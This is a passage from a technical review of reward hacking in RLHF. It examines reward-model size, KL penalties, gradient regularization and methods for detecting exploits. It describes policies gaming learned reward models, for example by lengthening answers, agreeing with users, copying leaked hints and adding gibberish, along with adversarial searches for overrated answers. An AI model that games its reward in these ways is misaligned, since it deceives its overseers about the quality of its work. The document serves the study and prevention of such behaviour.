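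To learn whether the penalty had hidden any errors, the developers would also need to vary λ alone for the 7-billion-parameter model, up to about 0.1, and to keep and score the checkpoints after the collapse. Choosing the best checkpoint from before the collapse is sensible for a product, but it discards the part of the run in which the two explanations predict different results.

Nvidia's later recipe, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), puts RLHF after training on instructions, training on several other domains, and distillation. The policy therefore starts RLHF with different behavior, so the earlier comparison of reward-model sizes might not hold for it.

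### Four judge sizes without a penalty

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, come closer to the full design. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters to predict the 0-to-9 score that a much larger gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, would give an answer. They then trained three policies against these judges at λ = 0, for up to 1,200 steps.

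Most of the policies eventually earned the maximum score from the judge that trained them. Their gold scores peaked and then fell badly with every judge size, even 14 billion parameters, but larger judges generally gave higher peaks and later declines. This is what one would expect if the small judges had more errors that the policy could reach.

With the 14-billion-parameter judge and one of the policies, the researchers also tried λ = 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Reward hacking appeared at every value. They did not vary λ for the smaller judges, so the experiment can't show whether a penalty protects a small judge less well than a large one.

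The way GRPO normalizes rewards may explain why even λ = 0.1 was not enough. The algorithm divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, and that deviation shrinks once nearly all the answers score close to 9. If it falls from 1 point to 0.1, a coefficient of 0.1 restrains the policy only as much as 0.01 would have on the original scale. The penalty can therefore weaken during a run even if λ stays fixed. This explanation is an inference from the formula, and the researchers did not test it.

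The same study shows how the crossed design could give the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues also trained judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters to reason before scoring. Policies trained against these judges kept earning higher scores from the gold judge until the end of training, which would make the smaller judges look adequate on the plot. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that the policies had learned to exploit the gold judge too.

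The lack of a full grid is probably due mainly to the computing time required. With a reasoning judge, one run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours on 64 A100 graphics processors, or 7,680 processor-hours. At that rate, a grid of three reward model sizes and five values of λ, with three seeds per setting, would take 45 runs and about 346,000 processor-hours. A developer could start with the smallest and largest reward models, each at λ = 0 and at the usual value, which would take 12 runs with three seeds per setting.

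### Choosing the horizontal axis

Which reward model looks better can depend on whether the developer compares policies after equal steps, at equal KL or at equal proxy scores.

Comparing policies at equal training steps is easiest and matches how developers budget for computation. But policies can move at different speeds, so the faster one may be further past its peak at the same step. Liu and colleagues find that larger judges delay reward hacking, though part of the delay could come from slower movement. Their plots use training steps, so they don't show whether it does.

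Comparing policies at equal KL removes differences in speed, and it is the natural choice for a claim about sufficiency at a given budget. But KL depends on answer length. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that implementations often estimate KL for each token, from the difference between the log-probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give it, and then sum the estimates over the answer. If two policies have each moved by 0.05 nats per token, but one writes 200 tokens and the other 400, their divergences are 10 and 20 nats.

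This matters in cases like *Nemotron-Cascade*, where the small reward model encouraged longer answers. At equal KL, the developer would compare an early checkpoint from the small model's run with a later one from the large model's. The small model would look better than it does in practice, where both runs might stop at the same step. Averaging KL per token avoids this but hides the growth in length, so the developer should plot length separately.

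Comparing policies at equal proxy scores instead measures how much real improvement each point of reward represents. The developer has to standardise the scores first, as with a held-out reward model. If the score is bounded, policies of different quality can also have nearly the same proxy score. After most of the policies trained by Liu and colleagues had reached 9, later checkpoints had nearly the same proxy score even though their gold scores kept falling.

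Ackermann and colleagues show that policies with similar proxy scores can have very different gold scores. They trained one policy with a fixed λ of 0.06 and another with λ = 0.3 and regular reference resets, which in theory should match the first after five rounds. At step 1,200 the proxy scores were similar, but the gold score was much higher with resets.

KL per answer, measured from the original reference policy, is therefore the best main axis for this experiment. If the small reward model also falls behind after the same number of training steps, the developer can be more confident that the choice of axis didn't cause the difference.

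### Gradient regularization and reference resets

The result with resets also bears on Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty acts much like early stopping, which would make varying λ unnecessary. Ackermann and colleagues plotted gold score against KL for a 1-billion-parameter policy that summarised Reddit posts, and resets did better than every fixed λ they tried. Reducing λ in steps during training, to match the formula's prediction for resets, closed only part of the gap.

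Resets raised the policy's win rate against reference summaries, as judged by the gold model, from 62.2% to 78.1%. A policy of 2.8 billion parameters trained without resets reached only 68.5%. Each reward model started from the same fine-tuned model as its policy, so the larger policy also had a larger reward model. For this task, resets helped more than nearly tripling the size of both models. With a Qwen policy of 1.5 billion parameters, however, resets made almost no difference (82.0% against 82.5%).

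The researchers think resets help by steering training towards flat maxima, where small changes to the policy's parameters barely change its reward. Their argument assumes that the gold reward changes smoothly, so that two answers within a distance δ of each other can differ in gold reward by at most Lδ for some constant L. If the proxy scores of such a pair differ by more than a larger amount K, some of that difference must be error. With P the probability of drawing such a pair from the policy, they prove that

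excess Bradley–Terry loss ≥ 2 · [σ(K) − σ(Lδ)]² · P

where σ is the logistic function and the excess is measured against the loss of the true reward. For example, if K = 3, Lδ = 0.5 and one pair in ten is of this kind, the excess loss is at least 0.022. Policies at flat maxima should produce fewer such pairs. The proof of that step assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, which language models don't have, so the experiments carry most of the weight.

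Gradient regularization encourages flatness directly by penalising the squared length of the policy's gradient. At each update, the algorithm computes the gradient, takes a tiny trial step along it, and computes it again on the same answers. The difference between the two gradients shows which direction would make the gradient smaller. The method needs no reference policy and does not limit KL.

On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, the researchers tested gradient regularization against resets, a KL penalty and no regularization for policies of up to 3 billion parameters. For the 3-billion policy, win rates were 44.2% without regularization, 49.2% with resets, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with gradient regularization. Gradient regularization also came first for the 0.5- and 1.5-billion policies, but the differences were smaller. In the three repeats for the 1.5-billion policy,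 it did best with the two weaker reward models, and resets did best with the most accurate one.

The smaller reward models also needed more data. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters were not accurate enough to use when trained on 43,008 preference pairs, so the researchers gave them 86,016. The 3-billion-parameter model was accurate enough with the smaller set. This difference in training data makes the comparison between sizes less informative, but it also suggests that a smaller reward model may save computation and yet need more labels.

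Their mathematics experiments show more clearly when a KL penalty helps. They trained policies on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reward came either from fixed rules or from a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that was given the correct answer. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

| Source of reward | Policy size | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
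| Rules | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rules | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The penalty reduced accuracy when the reward came from rules and increased it when the reward came from the judge. For the larger policy with the judge, which had 37.5% accuracy before training, the penalty determined whether training succeeded or failed badly. A developer can use this pattern as a rough test. If raising λ improves the gold score, the reward model probably has errors that the policy would otherwise exploit. If raising λ lowers the gold score, the penalty is mainly preventing useful learning. The researchers did not tune λ for these runs, so a better value might have narrowed the gap between the KL penalty and gradient regularization.

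*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a similar drawback. In one setting where training was already suppressing reward hacking, raising the KL coefficient to 0.3 removed that benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, averaged over 10 seeds. The penalty kept the policy close to the starting model's mix of honest and exploitative answers, while training without the penalty would have reached a better mix.

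Ackermann and colleagues also replaced the 1.5-billion-parameter judge with stronger ones of 3 and 4 billion parameters. With gradient regularization, the smallest judge produced about as good a policy as a stronger judge did without it. Results from varying the KL penalty and the reward model's size together under one training algorithm may therefore not hold for another.

### Exploitation or ordinary instability

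A run can collapse without any reward hacking. If the learning rate is too high or a few extreme rewards dominate an update, the policy's answers can become worse by every measure, including the proxy reward. A larger reward model might prevent this just by giving smoother rewards. The developer would then be wrong to conclude that the small model had exploitable errors.

The next table lists signs that should help distinguish the two failures. They follow from how each one works, and none is decisive alone.

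| Observation | Exploitation | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy score as the gold score falls | Stays high or keeps rising | Falls too, or swings widely |
| Repeats with new seeds | Failure at a similar KL | Failure at scattered points, or only in some runs |
| Lower learning rate | Failure at a later step but a similar KL | Failure at a much higher KL, or none |
| Reward shaping | The exploit still earns the highest reward | The run often recovers |

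*Nemotron-Cascade* does not define collapse in these terms. Its developers found that prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often led to instability or collapse, which they attribute to misleading rewards, so they restricted RLHF to prompts from the preference dataset. Both instability and exploitation may have contributed to the failures with the 7-billion-parameter model.

Their own figures suggest that stabilising a run does not always reduce exploitation. Adding reward shaping moved the 7-billion-parameter model's best checkpoint from step 550 to step 950 and raised its ArenaHard score by 2.1 points, but its score with style control fell by 0.8. The difference between the two scores grew from 2.1 points to 5.0. With 500 prompts and one run per setting, none of these changes is certain, but they are what one would expect if the longer run had mostly improved the policy's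 style.

The arithmetic of reward shaping explains how this could happen. Suppose seven answers in a group of eight score 0 and the eighth, an exploit, scores 10. After shaping, the exploit gets 0.99 and each of the others gets −0.36. The exploit can no longer overwhelm the rest of the batch, but training still makes it more likely.

The size of the gradient is a less reliable sign. In one of the GSM8K runs with a judge, Ackermann and colleagues saw it rise just as reward hacking began. But it also rose sharply after each reference reset in their summarisation runs, and those runs ended with better policies. They also warn that a reward model could have a flat region of wrong answers. Gradient regularization might then lead the policy towards those answers, and a small gradient would be a false sign that training was going well.

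## Identifying what the policy exploits

If repeated runs fail at a similar KL while the proxy score keeps rising, the policy is probably exploiting something, and the developer needs to know what. New training data can often correct a specific fault in the reward model, such as a preference for lists. A known fault is also easy to check for in a larger reward model.

### Length, formatting and agreement with the user

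Length, formatting and agreement with the user's opinions are the obvious features to check first. The developer measures each one in answers that the reference policy and the trained policy give to the same prompts. To measure agreement, the developer can ask each question twice, with the user stating opposite opinions, and count how often the answer changes to match the user's opinion.

The next step is to regress the proxy score on these features, comparing only answers to the same prompt, and then do the same with the gold score. Each regression gives a slope b for every feature. If a feature changes by Δf during training, it adds about

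(b_proxy − b_gold) · Δf

to the proxy-gold gap. The table works through an invented example, with both scores on one scale.

| Feature | Change in training | Effect on proxy score | Effect on gold score | Contribution to gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 100 more tokens | +0.40 | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| Lists | In 40% more of the answers | +0.20 | +0.04 | 0.16 |
| Agreement with the user | In 20% more of the answers | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
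| Everything else | | +0.30 | +0.25 | 0.05 |

Length raises the proxy score most, but some of that gain reflects better answers. Agreement with the user raises the score least, but it is the only feature that makes the answers worse.

Regression slopes can mislead because long answers may score well for the facts they contain rather than for their length. For a more direct test, the developer can rewrite a list as prose, keeping the content the same, and score both versions. The developer can also compare only answers that already match on the feature.

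In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter policies on three preference datasets and grouped the answers by length into 20-token bins. They then averaged the reward gain within the bins, which excludes any gain from moving to longer answers.

| Dataset | Average length before and after | Total reward gain | Gain at equal length | Share not due to length |
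|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, questions with human labels | 100, 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack, technical questions with upvotes | 203, 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD, dialogues with machine-made labels | 59, 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

On WebGPT and Stack, the answers had become so much longer that few groups contained answers from both policies. The researchers therefore trained again with λ three times as high, and the shares came to 15%, 57% and 19%. The high figure for Stack may be partly an artefact, since its answers started close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

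They also replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. Simulated judges preferred the resulting policies to the starting model 56%, 59% and 64% of the time, against 58%, 58% and 63% with the learned reward. The judges may favour length themselves, but that can't fully explain these results. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer answers than the length-only policy did (141 tokens against 118) but a win rate of only 48%, so training on length evidently changed something else as well.

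Balancing the WebGPT preference data by length removed the reward model's bias toward long answers, but also cut its accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. The model had apparently learned mostly to score longer answers higher.

More recent results are less bleak. Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AUTORULE*, trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against a learned reward model. It beat its starting model 82.2% of the time, or 72.7% after a statistical correction for length, so the correction left about 70% of its lead over an even 50%. A length penalty lowered the corrected figure slightly, to 71.0%. These are win rates, not reward gains, so they don't directly contradict the earlier shares. *Nemotron-Cascade*'s 7-billion-parameter reward model still rewarded length heavily in 2025, so developers should measure the effect for each reward model.

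Wang and Xiong's method could also suggest features that nobody thought to check. They had a reasoning model explain the preferences in 256 pairs, turned the explanations into rules, and merged the duplicates. A developer could do the same with pairs on which the proxy and the gold standard disagree. But such features are noisy. When Wang and Xiong had a model repeatedly check whether answers satisfied the rules, it gave its more common verdict only about 84% of the time. This noise pulls a regression slope towards zero, so a harmful feature can go undetected.

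### Outliers in the reward model's representation

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* describes a way to find suspicious answers without naming a feature first. It adds an information bottleneck to the reward model, which compresses each prompt and answer into a vector s. Training encourages this vector to keep what predicts people's preferences and discard the rest. The developer computes the mean μ and covariance Σ of these vectors for the reference policy's answers, then measures how far each new answer lies from them:

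D(s) = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which works like a z-score in many dimensions. If the reference vectors are normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, and the method flags any answer farther out than 99% of reference answers would be.

The researchers tested the idea with four policies of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled an answer as reward hacking if it was overcautious, off the point or repetitive. These answers were consistently far from the reference answers, while the trained policies' other answers were close. The share of flagged answers was low early in training and rose sharply later.

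The test also works on policies trained against an ordinary reward model, but only when outliers are measured in the bottleneck model's representation. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's representation did not reliably correspond to reward hacking. A developer with an ordinary small reward model would therefore have to train a bottleneck model as a detector.

False alarms matter most when exploits are rare. Among 10,000 answers with an exploit rate of 1.5%, a detector that catches every exploit would flag all 150 exploits and about 98 ordinary answers at the 1% threshold. At an exploit rate of 0.1%, it would flag 10 exploits and about 100 ordinary answers. The true number of false alarms is probably higher, because the method drops the most unusual reference answers before it measures the spread of the rest.

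Distance also measures unfamiliarity rather than quality, so a policy that learned a better way to answer could trigger the alarm, and a fluent falsehood that resembles the reference policy's usual answers might not. GPT-4 labeled conspicuous faults, so the good results may not extend to subtle ones.

### Gradient fingerprints

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, examine the policy instead of the reward model. For each answer, they compute the gradient that would make the policy more likely to produce it, using small sets of weights added to five layers. They compress this gradient into a fingerprint of 1,024 numbers and sort the fingerprints into two clusters. They then use a strong language model to identify which cluster contains the reward hacking, based on 16 typical answers from each.

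Their tests used tasks with known loopholes. In mathematics and coding, the prompt contained a disguised hint that gave away the solution. To determine whether the policy relied on the hint, the researchers swapped in a wrong one and checked whether the policy still answered correctly. In a set of logic questions, the loophole was guessing among the multiple-choice options.

The method reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of around 80% on coding and logic, compared with about 60% for the better of two earlier methods. But F1 depends on how common reward hacking is. If 80% of answers are hacks, flagging every answer gives an F1 of 89%. The make-up of the two clusters is easier to interpret.

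| Task and training step | Honest answers among those flagged | Hacks among those cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, steps 75 to 375 | 9–10% | 41–45% |
| Mathematics, step 5 | 36% | 20% |
| Mathematics, step 10 | 34% | 18% |
| Mathematics, step 15 | 23% | 25% |
| Mathematics, step 20 | 4.5% | 53% |

In coding, nearly all flagged answers were hacks, but so were more than 40% of the cleared answers. The language model that inspected the clusters labeled at least 94% of its sample from the cleared cluster honest. In mathematics, about 92% of all answers were hacks by step 20, so a method that divides answers into two groups of roughly similar size was bound to put many hacks in the wrong group.

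The same weakness would affect rare exploits, since an exploit in 1.5% of answers is unlikely to form its own cluster. Wang and colleagues also did not test the method on learned reward models. A policy that copies a leaked answer skips the reasoning it presents, which could plausibly be detectable in the gradient, whereas padding answers to raise the reward model's score may have no comparable effect.

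### Searching for overrated answers

Each of these methods examines answers that the policy already produces. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a separate policy to find errors the original policy hasn't reached, rewarding it for answers that a target reward model scored above average and a second reward model scored very low. The search succeeded if it found an answer that the target model scored above an ordinary one but an independent judge ranked below it.

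| Target reward model | Success, human judges | Success, DeepSeek-R1 | Success, Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Even the 340-billion-parameter model overrated bad answers in most cases. The smallest model did worst, but the three models also differ in training data and base model, and the search did not use the same second reward model for all of them. With about 50 human judgements per model, the difference between 83% and 79% could easily be due to chance. Llama 405B missed most of the faults that people saw in answers aimed at the 70-billion-parameter model. That reward model is also built on Llama, so Llama 405B may share some of its errors.

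Each reward model had a different weakness. The 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion model to answers without punctuation. Answers that got undeservedly high scores from one Nemotron model did not get them from the other.

The search may find an error in answers that the policy will almost never produce. Suppose the reference policy produces a class of bad answers with probability e^−60, and the reward model scores them two points too high. By the formula for the optimal policy, these answers make up half the output only when λ falls to 2/60, or about 0.033. The developer should therefore estimate how likely the reference policy is to produce such answers before rejecting a reward model because of them.

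### When a search finds nothing

Bukharin and colleagues also compared search methods on one 8-billion-parameter target reward model, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard. Here they counted an answer only if the target scored it above average and the gold model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. Neither replacing words with synonyms nor rewriting answers in other styles found any such answers on 128 test prompts. Training an ordinary policy for three times the usual number of steps found them on 1.3% of prompts. The adversarial search found them on every prompt.

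A developer who had tried only synonyms and changes of style would have concluded that this reward model was robust. If a method never succeeds on 128 prompts, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is about 2.3%, but that limit applies only to that method and is little evidence that the reward model is robust.

How much a failed search should reassure the developer depends on how likely the search was to find an exploit if one existed. If the developer initially puts the probability of a serious exploit at 50%, a failed search lowers it to 47% if the search had a 10% chance of finding such an exploit, and to 9% if it had a 90% chance. To estimate this chance, the developer can plant known faults in copies of the reward model, for instance by altering some preference labels, and count how many the search finds. The estimate will be too high if real faults are harder to find than planted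 ones.

Like a held-out reward model, the adversarial search misses any answer that every available reward model overrates. Disagreement between reward models also predicts the gold score poorly outside extreme cases. Its correlation with that score was −0.70 among answers from the search but only −0.05 among ordinary answers.

### Whether the small model's size is to blame

Once the developer identifies an exploit, they can use the larger reward model as a control. They collect pairs of answers that differ only in the exploited feature, put both models' scores on the same scale, and measure how much each model adds for the feature. People then judge how much the feature should count.

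| Small model adds | Larger model adds | People add | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | An error specific to the small model, perhaps because of its size |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Half of the small model's error is shared with the larger one |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | A shared error, so size is not the cause |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | A real improvement |

In the third case, switching to the larger reward model would not remove the exploit, so the developer should first check the preference data and anything else the two models share.

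The first case is harder to interpret because the error could be an accident of one training run. Size is a likely cause only if small models trained with new seeds also add about 0.9 points. Bukharin and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter experiment shows how easily such accidents arise. The target and the second reward model differed only in the order of their training data, and the search still succeeded on every prompt.

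How the developer found the exploit also matters. If the search used the larger model as its second scorer, it selected answers that the larger model scores low, so those low scores are not evidence that the small model's size caused the exploit. A fair comparison searches with equal effort for answers that only the small model overrates and answers that only the larger model overrates.

Bukharin and colleagues also repaired their 8-billion-parameter reward models by adding about 1,000 of the answers they had found to the preference data as rejected examples and retraining from scratch. After two rounds, the same search no longer succeeded, so a model of this size was large enough to reject these answers once its training data included examples of them. Policies trained on the repaired models kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps, although RewardBench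 accuracy rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%. Adding many more examples made the policies worse, possibly because the examples were too alike. The researchers did not try the repair on smaller reward models.
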